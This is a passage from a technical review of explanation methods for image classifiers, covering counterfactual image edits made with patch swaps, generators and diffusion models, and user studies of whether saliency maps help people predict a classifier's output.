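The result holds whether the user can change every feature, change only a few, or change them only in certain directions. It proves that the conflict exists in some models, not in all. But the photograph check has it despite being only a quadratic function, and Fokkema and colleagues expect it in most models that people use, including decision trees and neural networks. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is about what a map leaves out about the model, while this one applies even if whoever writes the advice knows the model completely.

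The size of the permitted change also matters. With a limit of 0.15, lightening works from 0.55 upwards and darkening from 0.45 downwards, and no permitted edit can get a picture in between accepted. The advice in that gap makes no difference, so it can pass gradually through zero. With a limit of 0.25, both changes work between 0.45 and 0.55, so the advice can switch anywhere in that range, but it must do so abruptly.

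The theorem also covers counterfactual explanations, because the difference between the altered image and the original is a list of one number per pixel. The nearest accepted image always gives useful advice, so for some models it must jump when the original changes slightly. Fokkema and colleagues give the example of a model that rejects every point inside a circle. The nearest accepted point is on the right edge for a point just right of the centre, but on the left edge for a point just left of it. They prove that the jumps disappear if the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them contains only accepted inputs. The photograph check's accepted inputs don't form a convex set, because it accepts photographs in which the person is very light or very dark but rejects the one halfway between, in which the person is grey.

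One workaround is to give several answers. The advice could be "lighten by 0.18 or darken by 0.22" at 0.52, and "lighten by 0.22 or darken by 0.18" at 0.48. The two messages differ only slightly, and the applicant can pick the change they are able to make. Another workaround is to describe the change using a more abstract feature. "Increase the contrast with the background" suits both photographs, though the applicant still has to choose whether to lighten or darken. If only one answer can be given, Fokkema and colleagues would prioritize usefulness over stability.

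### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017 to explain an automated decision by searching for a nearby input that leads to a different one. Their search looks for the altered input *x*′ that minimises

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the original, *y*′ is the output the user wants, *d* measures the distance between the two inputs, and λ sets how much the output counts. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to *y*′. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give a general form of this objective in *LeapFactual*. Their version allows any measure of classification error and puts the weight on the distance instead of the output. They warn that setting this weight too high produces adversarial examples, with changes too small to see.

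For example, suppose the bus-minus-truck gap is again 1.2, and changing any one of the crop's 150,000 or so values by one brightness level moves the gap by 0.00002. If every value changes by one level in the direction that favours "truck", nobody would see the difference, but the first-order prediction is that the gap falls by 3, far more than the 1.2 needed to flip the label. Suppose that replacing the windows with plain panels also flips the label, and changes 20,000 values by 60 levels each. If distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes, the invisible edit measures about 390 and the panels about 8,500, so a search for the smallest change will return the invisible edit.

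This answer satisfies the formula and would be useful to an attacker, but it wouldn't help a bus company choose a colour scheme. According to Cao and colleagues, the problem arises because real photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel grids, so the shortest path across the classifier's boundary can lead out of that part. Later methods therefore restrict where the new content may come from.

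### Taking the new content from another photograph

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, borrow it from a second photograph, called the distractor, which the network already assigns to the target class. The search works on the feature maps of a convnet:

1. Run both photographs through the earlier layers and keep the two grids of cells.
2. Copy one cell of the distractor's grid into one position in the original's grid, run the remaining layers, and record the log probability of the target class.
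3. Repeat this for every pair of positions and keep the best swap.
4. Add further swaps in the same way until the label changes.

With a 7 by 7 grid, the first swap alone involves 2,401 pairs. In symbols, the edited grid is

(1 − *a*) ∘ *F*(*I*) + *a* ∘ *P* *F*(*I*′)

*F*(*I*) and *F*(*I*′) are the grids of the original and the distractor. *P* rearranges the distractor's cells, *a* is 1 for the cells to replace and 0 for the rest, and ∘ multiplies cell by cell. The goal is to flip the label while replacing as few cells as possible.

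The user sees the two photographs with the swapped patches marked, and can read them as "this bird would be classified as the other species if this part looked like that part". That reading fails when the patches show different parts, such as a beak and a wing. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) require both patches to show the same part and choose the replacement patch from several distractor images. They report that their explanations are 27 per cent more consistent in matching parts than a competing method's, and that their search is about ten times as fast.

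Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, bring a saliency map back in. They compute a region heatmap for the original photograph and try its highest-scoring cells first. A segmentation program, which outlines objects, excludes the cells that lie on the background. They compared the three methods on ResNet-50 with photographs of 200 bird species:

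| Method | Average swaps before the label changes | Both patches contain a marked body part | Both contain the same body part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | 3.5 | 50.9% | 6.8% |
| Vandenhende and colleagues | 3.2 | 60.3% | 30.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3.0 | 61.9% | 29.1% |

The heatmap is only partly responsible for the shorter search. When Zhang and colleagues added it to the 2019 method without the segmentation, the average on these birds stayed at 3.5 swaps. With the segmentation, it fell to 3.0. Adding the heatmap to the 2022 method reduced the average from 3.2 to 2.9, and adding the segmentation reduced it to 2.8. But because the segmentation excludes the background, the search can no longer reveal a shortcut such as the network's reliance on the branch behind the bird.

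All three methods verify the label flip on the grid of features, not on a photograph. Pasting the distractor's pixels into the original photograph may have a different effect, because it also changes neighbouring cells in the grid. Testing an actual edit requires running the whole network on the pasted photograph.

### Letting a generator draw the new content

A generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. The search can change the code instead of the pixels, so every candidate is an image the generator can produce. This excludes most edits that only add invisible speckle. The objective stays the same, except that *x* and *x*′ are now the images generated from the original and altered codes.

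Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues went further in 2021 with StylEx, which uses the classifier to help train the generator. Cao and colleagues describe StylEx as a version of StyleGAN, a well-known image generator, with style controls specific to the classifier. A user can adjust one control at a time, rerun the classifier, and see whether the label depends on, for example, how wide an animal opens its mouth. However, a control may change more than one visible property, and each new classifier needs a new generator.

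Diffusion models have since become a common choice. DiME and its faster successor FastDiME add noise to the photograph once, then use the classifier's gradient to steer the denoising towards the target class. ACE passes its gradients through the noising and denoising steps to filter out adversarial directions, then restores the original pixels where it can.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, tested whether flips made this way are specific to one network. They trained a second network to imitate the classifier from a different random start, then checked whether the edited image also changed the second network's label. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of attempts that flipped the original classifier, a ResNet-18, followed by the percentage of those flips that also flipped the second network. SCE is their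 method.

| Task | DiME | FastDiME | ACE | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | 100 / 91 | 100 / 78 | 99 / 98 | 81 / 93 |
| Blond or not | 92 / 64 | 75 / 52 | 51 / 80 | 91 / 98 |
| Smiling or not, with a planted copyright tag | 89 / 12 | 58 / 15 | 34 / 56 | 94 / 100 |
| Benign or malignant tissue | 93 / 45 | 78 / 60 | 57 / 29 | 53 / 100 |

A method can therefore have a high flip rate and still perform poorly. For the faces with the copyright tag, DiME flipped the label in 89 of 100 attempts, but the second network confirmed only about 11 of those flips. Using a generator reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. In a test on simple synthetic images, removing the diffusion model from SCE lowered its confirmed share from 96 to 41 per cent, but DiME, which uses a diffusion model, reached only 28 per cent on the same images.

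The comparison probably favours SCE, because SCE searches with a smoothed imitation of the classifier and the test is based on another imitation. An unconfirmed flip still changes the original classifier's prediction, but there is no sign that a slightly different version of the edit, such as a real beard in place of a generated one, would have the same effect.

Bender and colleagues also use SCE to find a second edit by forbidding the changes it made the first time. For one smiling face, it found two edits that removed the label "smiling". One covered the smile with heavy make-up, and the other outlined the face in black without touching the smile. This resembles the workaround of offering several answers, and a developer can learn more from both images than from either alone.

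Flow matching, a relative of diffusion, learns a smooth path from random noise to images. LeapFactual, the method from Cao and colleagues, first runs the path backwards under the current label, which removes information about the class and keeps the rest, such as the handwriting style of a digit. It then runs the path forwards under the target label. It can do this in small steps and check the classifier's prediction after each one. Because it needs only the predictions, not the gradients, it also works for classifiers whose internals the user can't access.

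Cao and colleagues tested it on 1,024 generated faces, using CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to classify each face as smiling or not. The share of faces with the target label was 71 per cent after 5 steps and 99 per cent after 20. The extra steps also made the faces less like the originals. Structural similarity (SSIM) fell from 0.564 to 0.525, and LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference, rose from 0.149 to 0.180, compared with 0.555 for randomly paired faces. Flip rates from different methods are therefore hard to compare without a stated limit on how far the image may change.

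Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, set such a limit and do without a generator. They object that a generator explains one opaque model with another. Their method turns a scan that the classifier calls healthy into one that it calls diseased:

1. Find the most similar scan that the classifier calls diseased.
2. Look up its minimal sufficient region, which a program has found beforehand.
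3. Place a small rectangle at the same location in the healthy scan.
4. Move the pixel values in the rectangle step by step towards values from that region, and rerun the classifier each time.
5. If the label doesn't change, try a larger rectangle.

They tested it on 560 brain scans with a ResNet-50 and on 277 photographs of skin lesions with another convnet. The best version, which uses regions both necessary and sufficient for the diagnosis, changed the label of 85 per cent of the brain scans within an LPIPS limit of 0.25 and 67 per cent of the skin photographs within a looser limit of 0.48. Two generative methods changed the label of more skin photographs under an even looser limit, but mostly through large alterations. This is one of the few cases where an explanation made by covering parts of an image leads directly to an edit with a known result, although the explanation comes from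 a different image.

In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) edit images and text together for classifiers that take both. They accept an edit only if the new label survives several rounds of adding noise to the image and removing it, which should filter out fragile label changes. Their edits changed the prediction for 98.5 per cent of a set of chest X-rays with written reports, at an SSIM of 0.951 and an LPIPS of 0.036. Each search took about a minute on one graphics processor.

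### A tested edit compared with a map

A counterfactual image specifies the edit completely, and the classifier's output for it is already known. The heatmap of the stop sign did not show whether colour or shape mattered, but a blue stop sign that the classifier labels "billboard" shows that this particular blue was enough to change the prediction.

The drawback is that the user learns about only one edit. Suppose the search finds that replacing a bus's windows with plain panels changes the prediction to "truck". The bus company still wouldn't know what would happen if it covered the windows with advertisements, replaced only half of them, or replaced the windows on another model of bus. A saliency map scores every part of the photograph, so it at least suggests where to look next. User studies would have to test whether people can use one example to predict the effects of other edits.

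A failed search is also weak evidence that the label is stable. ACE found an edit that changed the prediction for only 34 per cent of the faces with a copyright tag, while SCE found one for 94 per cent of them, so many of ACE's failures must be due to its search rather than to a stable label. A supplier who reports that "no edit to the marker changed the diagnosis" should say which edits the program tried, and how many.

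An edit that only just flips the label may also be a poor guide to larger edits. Cao and colleagues illustrated this by training a weak classifier on a fifth of the available galaxy pictures, then adding altered pictures to its training data under their new labels. Pictures altered just enough to flip the label lowered its accuracy from 81.1 to 79.7 per cent, while pictures pushed further towards the target class raised it to 82.4 per cent. The first group had crossed the classifier's boundary without looking much like galaxies of the target class. For predicting this classifier's output, though, the edit that only just flips the label is more informative, because it shows how small a change is enough.

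### How a found edit can mislead

Generators often change several properties at once, because those properties occurred together in their training images. Bender and colleagues show faces that the classifier stops labeling "blond" when the hair gets darker, and others where the method alters features that distinguish men from women. The second result suggests that the classifier uses gender as a shortcut. But if an edited face has both darker hair and a beard, we can't tell from the image alone which change affected the prediction. Cao and colleagues explain that in an ordinary generator, the same numbers in the code control both the class and everything else, so it is hard to change one without changing the other.

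The search can also miss the cue that matters most. Bender and colleagues trained a network to classify pictures of a square on a plain background by the square's brightness. In the training images, the background's brightness was correlated with the square's, and the network learned to rely mainly on the background. They compared how often each method's edits focused on the background with how often the background was really the dominant cue. A score of 100 means the two match. SCE scored 104, ACE 37, FastDiME 7 and DiME 0. A developer who looked only at DiME's successful flips would have missed the network's main cue.

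Some failures come from the generator itself. When Kelly and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of generator, to alter their scans, the altered images were much more alike than the originals. The GAN had apparently learned one pattern that the classifier labels as diseased and added it to every scan. The diffusion model sometimes returned what looked like a different patient's scan. Both kinds of image change the label, but they don't isolate what would have to change in the original patient's scan.

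Turning a photograph into a code and back changes it slightly, even without an edit. Cao and colleagues compare their altered digits with these reconstructions, not with the original pictures, so their similarity figures leave out whatever the reconstruction lost. A user should first run the classifier on the unedited reconstruction. If reconstruction alone lowers the bus-minus-truck gap from 1.2 to 0.5, more than half of the drop needed to flip the prediction comes from the reconstruction rather than from editing the windows.

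Some edits can be made to an image but not to the person or thing it shows. A generator may narrow an applicant's jaw, or fade a tumour but leave the swelling around it. Fokkema and colleagues define recourse so that the user can declare some features fixed or let a feature, such as age, change in only one direction. For images, the simplest equivalent is a mask that limits where the search may make changes. Kelly's and Hasić's methods both accept one. A mask can keep the jaw as it is, but it doesn't ensure that the new content inside the permitted area is possible.

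How much medical plausibility matters depends on what the edit is for. Kelly and colleagues argue that an auditor doesn't need a medically plausible image. If a small smudge that no disease could cause changes the prediction from "healthy" to "diseased", the auditor has found a fault in the classifier. But a doctor who took the same image as a picture of early disease would be badly misled. Hasić and colleagues warn that an edit can change the prediction and score high on similarity without making clinical sense. Nobody has yet tested whether clinicians find the edits from Kelly's method useful.

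### Applying each change separately

When a found edit contains several changes, the user can work out which of them caused the flip by making each one alone. Suppose a generator turns the photograph of the bus into a "truck" by replacing the windows with panels, turning the street into a building site, and repainting the body. With three changes there are eight combinations. The figures are invented:

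| Changes applied | Bus minus truck | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | bus |
| Panels | 0.3 | bus |
| Building site | 0.7 | bus |
| Paint | 1.1 | bus |
| Panels and building site | −0.4 | truck |
| Panels and paint | 0.2 | bus |
| Building site and paint | 0.6 | bus |
| All three | −0.5 | truck |

No single change flips the label, but the panels and the building site together do. The paint hardly matters. Someone who saw only the generated image might have blamed the missing windows and told the company that panelled buses will be classified as trucks, but this one isn't classified as a truck on an ordinary street.

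The number of combinations doubles with each additional change, so testing every combination of ten changes would take 1,024 runs. Applying each change alone to the original, and then undoing each change alone in the fully edited image, takes only 22 runs, including one for each of the two complete images. The first set of tests shows which changes are enough alone to flip the label, and the second shows which are necessary for the full edit to flip it. In the example, undoing the paint leaves the label at "truck", while undoing either of the other changes restores "bus". These tests can miss some combinations, such as two changes out of ten that flip the label only together, when other changes could take their place.

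The user can apply one change alone by copying the relevant region from the altered image into the original. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) uses this technique to test which highlighted features matter. It copies regions rather than removing them because removal leaves an unfamiliar gap. It takes them from generated images rather than from real photographs of another class, as patch swapping does, because features copied from a different photograph can leave more artefacts. A sensible control is to copy the same region from the generator's reconstruction of the unedited photograph, which introduces the same seams and generated texture without the change.

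Copying regions can't separate two changes to the same pixels. If the generator turns a red octagonal sign into a blue triangle, the user has to make a blue octagon and a red triangle and test each.

For a classifier that reads both an image and a text, Hasić and colleagues automate this separation. They record the classifier's score for the original pair, the fully edited pair, and the two pairs in which only the image or only the text is edited. This works like the four-run test for two covered regions, except that it measures the effect of restoring each part instead of covering it.

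One such classifier was trained on chest X-rays and reports. Six per cent of the X-rays had a hospital marker printed on them, and all of those were labelled abnormal. In one X-ray, removing the marker changed the prediction from "abnormal" to "normal", while editing only the report left it at "abnormal". A second classifier had learned that a mark in the corner of a picture means the digit 0, so it labelled a marked 7 as "0". Removing the mark changed the answer to "7", while editing only the text left it at "0". Making both edits together changed it to "8".

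## Testing whether explanations help people predict edits

Someone who has seen how one edit changed a classifier's output may still be unable to predict the effect of the next. An accurate saliency map also won't help someone who misreads it. Researchers can test both kinds of explanation by counterfactual simulation. A participant sees an image, the classifier's output for it, and an edited version, and predicts the output for the edited version. The researcher runs the classifier on the edited version and counts the correct predictions.

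### What a sound test needs

The number of correct predictions means little unless another group makes the same predictions without an explanation. Even without a map, most people would guess that a bus detector will miss a bus behind a large blur, and they would often be right. The comparison group should consist of different people and should see everything else the first group sees, including any practice images with the classifier's outputs. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, criticise an earlier study in which the same participants answered first without explanations and then with them, because practice alone could have improved their answers.

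Colin and colleagues also gave one group saliency maps of the kind vision scientists use, computed from the photograph alone without the classifier. If these maps had helped as much as real explanations, the benefit would have come from people looking at the pictures more closely.

The edits in the test must be new to the participants, who could otherwise answer correctly from memory. They should also resemble the edits the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. If people can predict the effect of a grey square in a new position, that doesn't show they could predict the effect of a new colour scheme.

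The outcomes need to be balanced too. Suppose only 20 of 100 edits change the label. A participant who always answers "no change" gets 80 right. Another participant recognises 12 of the 20 changes and 60 of the 80 cases without a change, and so gets 72 right, although only this participant can distinguish edits that change the label from edits that don't. The researcher can use equal numbers of both outcomes, or calculate the accuracy for each outcome and average the two, which gives the first participant 50 per cent and the second 67.5 per cent.

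Explanations can also reveal the model's output directly. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) describes a map that highlights the upper half of the image whenever a model detects a bird and the lower half whenever it doesn't. Anyone who notices this pattern can name every output without knowing anything about how the model recognises birds. To prevent this, Colin and colleagues showed maps with the practice images but not during the test.

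Hiding the saliency map makes the test stricter than real life, because a person planning an edit usually has the map of that photograph, so it makes sense to run the test both with and without it. The hidden version measures whether people have learned a rule about the classifier, while the visible version measures whether a map helps with the photograph it belongs to. A visible map can also reveal the classifier's output for the original photograph, and telling all participants that output removes this simplest leak.

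Finally, the groups must be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 57 to 62 per cent correct, a study needs about 1,500 answers per group, for example from 125 people answering 12 questions each. It needs more people if one person's answers are more alike than answers from different people.

### Blurring photographs of buses and trains

Im and colleagues tested how well people could predict the effect of an actual edit. They trained a ResNet18 to detect whether a photograph contained a bus or a train. The edit blurred a randomly placed box spanning 60 per cent of the photograph's width and height. Participants studied 32 practice pairs with the detector's outputs before and after the blur. They then saw 12 new pairs with the detector's output for the sharp version only, and predicted whether the blur would change it.

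One group received no maps. The others received SmoothGrad maps, Grad-CAM maps or an artificial "oracle" map, either with the practice pairs only or during the test as well. The researchers recruited 43 people with some experience of machine learning and kept the results of 42, which left between five and seven in each of the seven groups. Without maps, participants were right 56.9 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 11.5 percentage points either side. The other groups did as follows:

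| Map | Shown in practice only | Shown in practice and test |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 65.3% ± 12.3 | 63.3% ± 11.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 63.1% ± 10.4 | 58.3% ± 11.5 |
| Oracle | 54.2% ± 11.6 | 68.1% ± 10.8 |

None of these results differed significantly from those of the group without maps. The smallest p-value was 0.171, and the threshold for significance was 0.0083 because the researchers made six comparisons.

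This is weak evidence that maps don't help. The interval is about as wide as it would be if the 72 answers from the group without maps were independent. But those answers came from six people, so one person's misunderstanding could affect 12 of them, and the true uncertainty is probably larger. Even with independent answers, a study of this size would probably detect a benefit only if it were around 25 points or larger. Im and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed small improvements.

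The oracle was intended as a rough upper limit on how much a saliency map could help. When the detector had found a bus or train, the oracle highlighted a vehicle, if there was one. Otherwise, it scattered the highlights at random. Participants already knew the detector's answer for the sharp photograph, so they learned nothing new from the type of pattern, and highlighting a bus adds little for someone who can already see it. The oracle's failure in this task therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from a map with more information about the detector, such as how much of a bus must be visible for it to be detected.

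In the practice pairs, blurring never changed the detector's answer from "absent" to "present", a simple pattern that participants could have used. When asked to describe the detector, 5 of the 6 people without maps mentioned this pattern (83.3 per cent), compared with 3 of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM (12.5 per cent) and 4 of the 12 with the oracle (33.3 per cent). Im and colleagues take this as some evidence that explanations can make people miss simple patterns. But participants with maps may have noticed the pattern and written about the maps instead.

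Knowing the pattern didn't lead to good predictions either. If the detector's first answer was "absent" for half the test photographs, and the pattern still held, a person who used it and guessed on the rest would be right about 75 per cent of the time. No group did that well, not even the one in which nearly everybody mentioned the pattern. Participants may have expected the blur to hide more vehicles from the detector than it did. One participant in another group called the detector "surprisingly resilient". The researchers had balanced the photographs by whether they contained a bus or train, which doesn't guarantee equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers.

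The same people also judged which of two models was more likely to classify a photograph correctly. They were right 67.8 per cent of the time without maps, 80.0 per cent with SmoothGrad maps shown only during practice, and 48.9 per cent with maps shown during both practice and the test. The last result narrowly missed the threshold for a significant difference (p = 0.010). A visible map may distract people from what they learned in practice. Of the participants who saw maps only during practice, 38.9 per cent said they compared the question with similar examples, against 5.6 per cent of those who saw maps throughout.

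### Predicting the output for new photographs

Larger studies have asked people to predict a classifier's output for new, unedited photographs. This tests whether they have learned a general rule about the classifier. A person could know the rule and still misjudge how much a single edit would change the score.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a VGG16 network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Everyone could consult 12 similar photographs with the network's results, and half the participants also saw maps of those 12 made by layer-wise relevance propagation. No one saw a map of the photograph they were asked about.

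Participants who saw saliency maps were right 60.7 per cent of the time, and those who didn't were right 55.1 per cent of the time. The difference was just significant (p = 0.045), but it was less than one extra correct answer in 14. Across all groups, people were right 79.4 per cent of the time when the network had correctly detected the animal, and less than half the time when it had made a mistake. They expected the network to be right in 67.3 per cent of cases, but it was right in 42.9 per cent.

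The maps also changed which features participants thought the network was sensitive to. With maps, 83.9 per cent of the features they listed were ones a map could highlight, such as legs, ears or the animal's outline, compared with 54.6 per cent without maps. People without maps more often mentioned colour and background. Someone who had studied the maps might therefore be less likely to consider that changing the lighting could affect the output. Alqaraawi and colleagues also point out that users can't learn from a map how far the score would drop if a feature were absent.

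The study left out photographs for which the network's score was close to the detection threshold, because participants in pilot tests found those results almost impossible to predict. This omission matters for edits because small edits are most likely to change the network's answer when the score is close to the threshold.

Colin and colleagues ran a much larger set of experiments, with 1,150 participants and three classification tasks. About 240 people per task passed the screening, roughly 30 in each group. They studied five photographs with the classifier's outputs, predicted the outputs for seven new ones without maps, and did this three times. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in the last round for some of the groups:

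| Maps shown in practice | Husky or wolf | Two plant families | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Plain gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and covering parts of the image helped significantly in the husky task. In the plant task, which used photographs of leaves, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped. None of the six methods helped with the foxes.

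The researchers had trained the husky classifier, an InceptionV1 network, to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. When maps highlight snow in several photographs, people can easily put the classifier's rule into words. They could probably also use that rule to predict the effect of replacing the snow with grass, but the experiment didn't test this.

With the foxes, a map may highlight the ears of both species without showing which ear shape is evidence for which species. Colin and colleagues measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that maps helped less when the regions were more alike. They compared only three tasks, so other differences between the tasks could explain this. But the result fits the earlier stop sign example, where the heatmap didn't separate colour from shape.

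*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps from 52 publications. The maps sometimes improved people's performance, but often had no effect and sometimes made it worse. They helped more often in tasks about the classifier, such as predicting its output, than in tasks where people had to classify the images themselves.

In tasks about the classifier, maps usually helped only with images that it got wrong. Müller cites a 2022 experiment by Yang and colleagues as one example. People without maps also tend to trust the classifier too much on such images, as in Alqaraawi's study. A highlight on the wrong part of a photograph may make people doubt the classifier without showing them which edit would correct the mistake.

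The results of the 68 studies depended heavily on the choice of comparison group and surprisingly little on the choice of saliency method. Müller also warns that people often like explanations that don't improve their performance. A supplier's report that customers found the heatmaps helpful therefore doesn't show that those customers can predict the effects of edits.

### Counterfactual images compared with a plain grid

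A developer could also learn about a classifier without any explanation method, by looking at many images sorted by its output. Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021), in *Two4Two*, proposed this as a baseline for explanations to beat. They created pictures of two invented animals made of blocks, so that nobody would have prior ideas about how to recognise them. The software controls properties such as colour and pose separately, so researchers can make any of them a shortcut for the classifier. They showed 30 people a grid of 150 pictures in five columns, from "confidently one animal" to "confidently the other". Of these people, 83 per cent recognised that the classifier used the position of the limbs, but only 43 per cent noticed that it used colour and 47 per cent rotation.

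Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, then compared a smaller grid of 50 pictures with counterfactual images. The classifier was an invertible network, which can turn its internal features back into a picture. To make a counterfactual, they shifted those features in the direction that changes the logit and converted the result into a picture. Each row of counterfactuals showed one animal gradually changing until the classifier assigned it to the other class.

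The study collected responses from 240 people and analysed 192. Participants rated each of five properties as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier. The correct answer was "relevant" for the legs, colour and block shape, and "irrelevant" for the background and posture. To check which properties mattered, the researchers changed one at a time and recorded how often the predicted class flipped.

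| Property | Changes that flipped the label | Median change in logit | Correct ratings with grid | Correct ratings with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of legs | 41.7% | 2.49 | 85.9% | 100% |
| Animal's colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| Shape of blocks | 3.9% | 0.58 | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.52 | 95.8% | 79.0% |
| Posture (rotation or bending) | 3.5–3.6% | 0.61–0.67 | 70.4% | 71.0% |

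Overall, participants were right 84.5 per cent of the time with counterfactuals and 80.8 per cent with the grid, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Counterfactuals were significantly better for the legs and the colour, but worse for the background. One reason is that the generated pictures changed the background slightly, and 12 of the 21 people who noticed concluded that the background mattered. This is the problem described earlier of generators that change several properties at once.

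The researchers excluded participants whose written answers showed they had misunderstood the task or copied their responses. This removed 18 of the 80 people in the counterfactual group and 9 of the 80 in the grid group, so the remaining members of the two groups may have differed in ability or effort.

The table also shows why rating a property is different from predicting an edit. Changing the posture flipped the label almost as often as changing the shape of the blocks, and moved the logit slightly more. Yet the correct rating was "irrelevant" for posture and "relevant" for shape, because the effect of shape had a partly consistent direction. A linear fit to the change in shape explained 31 per cent of the variation in the logit change, compared with 75 per cent for colour and almost nothing for posture. A participant who correctly rated posture as irrelevant might predict that rotating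 an animal never changes the label, and would be wrong about one time in 28.

Many participants also expected a relevant property to decide every case. Some rejected colour because they saw blue animals of both kinds, even though blue made one kind more likely. Most who reasoned this way missed the colour shortcut. People who expect a property to decide every case will probably also overestimate how reliably editing it changes the label.

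Sixt and colleagues tested a type of explanation related to saliency maps, but not saliency maps themselves. It collects example images and highlights the regions that match a pattern found inside the network. Participants who used it were right about 32 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Many couldn't tell whether the highlight on an animal referred to its colour, shape or position, and saliency maps have the same problem.

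### Showing people what other edits did

Another way to help people predict an edit's effect is to show them the results of similar edits. This worked for the students who used structured attention graphs. *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2021) tested a simpler version with a model that answers questions about photographs, such as "What sport is being played?".

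Participants recruited online saw a photograph, a question and the model's answer. One group also saw two edited copies with the model's answers to the same question. In each copy, a generator had removed part of the scene and filled the gap with background. Both groups then saw a new edited copy with a different part removed and predicted whether the model's answer would change.

The researchers chose the three parts using records of where people had looked to answer the question. These attention records only determined the edits, and participants did not see them as heatmaps. The table shows accuracy averaged over the model's two kinds of case, so that always giving the same answer would score 50 per cent:

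| Part removed in the test | No examples | Two edits with known results |
|---|---|---|
| Least attended | 54.2% | 62.5% |
| In between | 56.3% | 66.4% |
| Most attended | 62.9% | 66.0% |
| All tests together | 61.3% | 67.0% |

The examples helped with all three kinds of removal. Without them, people did best when the removed part was one that humans would look at, probably because they could guess that hiding a tennis racket might change the answer. The examples improved accuracy by only about 3 points for those parts, compared with 8 to 10 points for the others. Seeing tested edits may be most useful when the model responds to something people wouldn't expect.

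This is good evidence that knowing the results of some edits helps people predict the result of another edit to the same photograph. Still, participants were wrong about a third of the time, and the examples gave them information that the other group didn't have. The experiment doesn't show whether two carefully chosen edits are better than two random edits to the same photograph.

In a second task, participants predicted whether the model would answer the same question correctly for a different photograph. For this task, the researchers tried several kinds of example, including edits chosen using the model's attention weights, which control how much each part of the image contributes as the network combines information.

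| Examples shown | Right when the model was right | Right when the model was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 45.6% | 58.0% |
| Two random photographs and questions | 78.3% | 46.3% | 62.3% |
| Edits chosen by human attention | 73.1% | 54.5% | 63.8% |
| Edits chosen by model attention | 77.2% | 42.8% | 60.0% |
| Real photographs with a different answer | 85.9% | 43.8% | 64.9% |

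Edits chosen by the model's attention didn't significantly improve people's predictions compared with no examples, and the average was lower than with random photographs. The edits mainly made participants predict success more often, both when the model was right and when it was wrong. This may be because removing a high-attention region doesn't always change the model's answer. If neither edit changed it, the model may have looked more reliable than it was.

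Alipour and colleagues conclude that controlled edits are better than random examples, but their figures support this only weakly. Edits chosen by human attention beat random examples by just 1.5 points, a gap that chance could produce even with about 5,600 answers in each group. The researchers also didn't use the model's attention to choose edits for the first task, so the disappointing result concerns only new photographs. It doesn't show whether edits chosen that way would help people predict the effect of removing something else from the same photograph.

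### When the explanation answers the question directly

Explanations showed the clearest benefit on a much simpler problem. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, asked people whether a model's output would rise if one of its two input numbers increased. After 15 practice questions with feedback, participants answered 15 new ones. Each group had 20 people, and those given explanations could see them during the test.

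| Explanation | Correct answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | ± 5.6 |
| LIME | 69.4% | ± 12.4 |
| SHAP | 41.4% | ± 6.1 |

LIME helped because it fits a linear function to the model's outputs near the input, so the sign of each feature's coefficient usually shows whether a small increase in that feature will raise the output. SHAP can give a feature the same score whether a small increase would raise or lower the output.

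The models in the experiment had learned functions with a peak or a valley for each input. Suppose the part of the score that depends on the second input, *x*₂, is −(*x*₂ − 12.5)², and *x*₂ is spread evenly between 7.5 and 17.5 in the data, so this part averages −8.33. It equals −0.25 at both *x*₂ = 12 and *x*₂ = 13, so SHAP attributes about +8.1 to *x*₂ in both cases. But a small increase in *x*₂ raises the score at 12 and lowers it at 13. LIME's line, if fitted closely enough around the input, has a slope of about +1 at 12 and −1 at 13.

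People's answers here reflect the weakness that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for complete and linear methods. Even so, LIME may not help with photographs. A person can read two coefficients and find the one the question is about, but an edit to a photograph may change thousands of pixels at once. LIME for images also usually works by hiding regions, so its scores describe the effect of hiding a region rather than repainting it.

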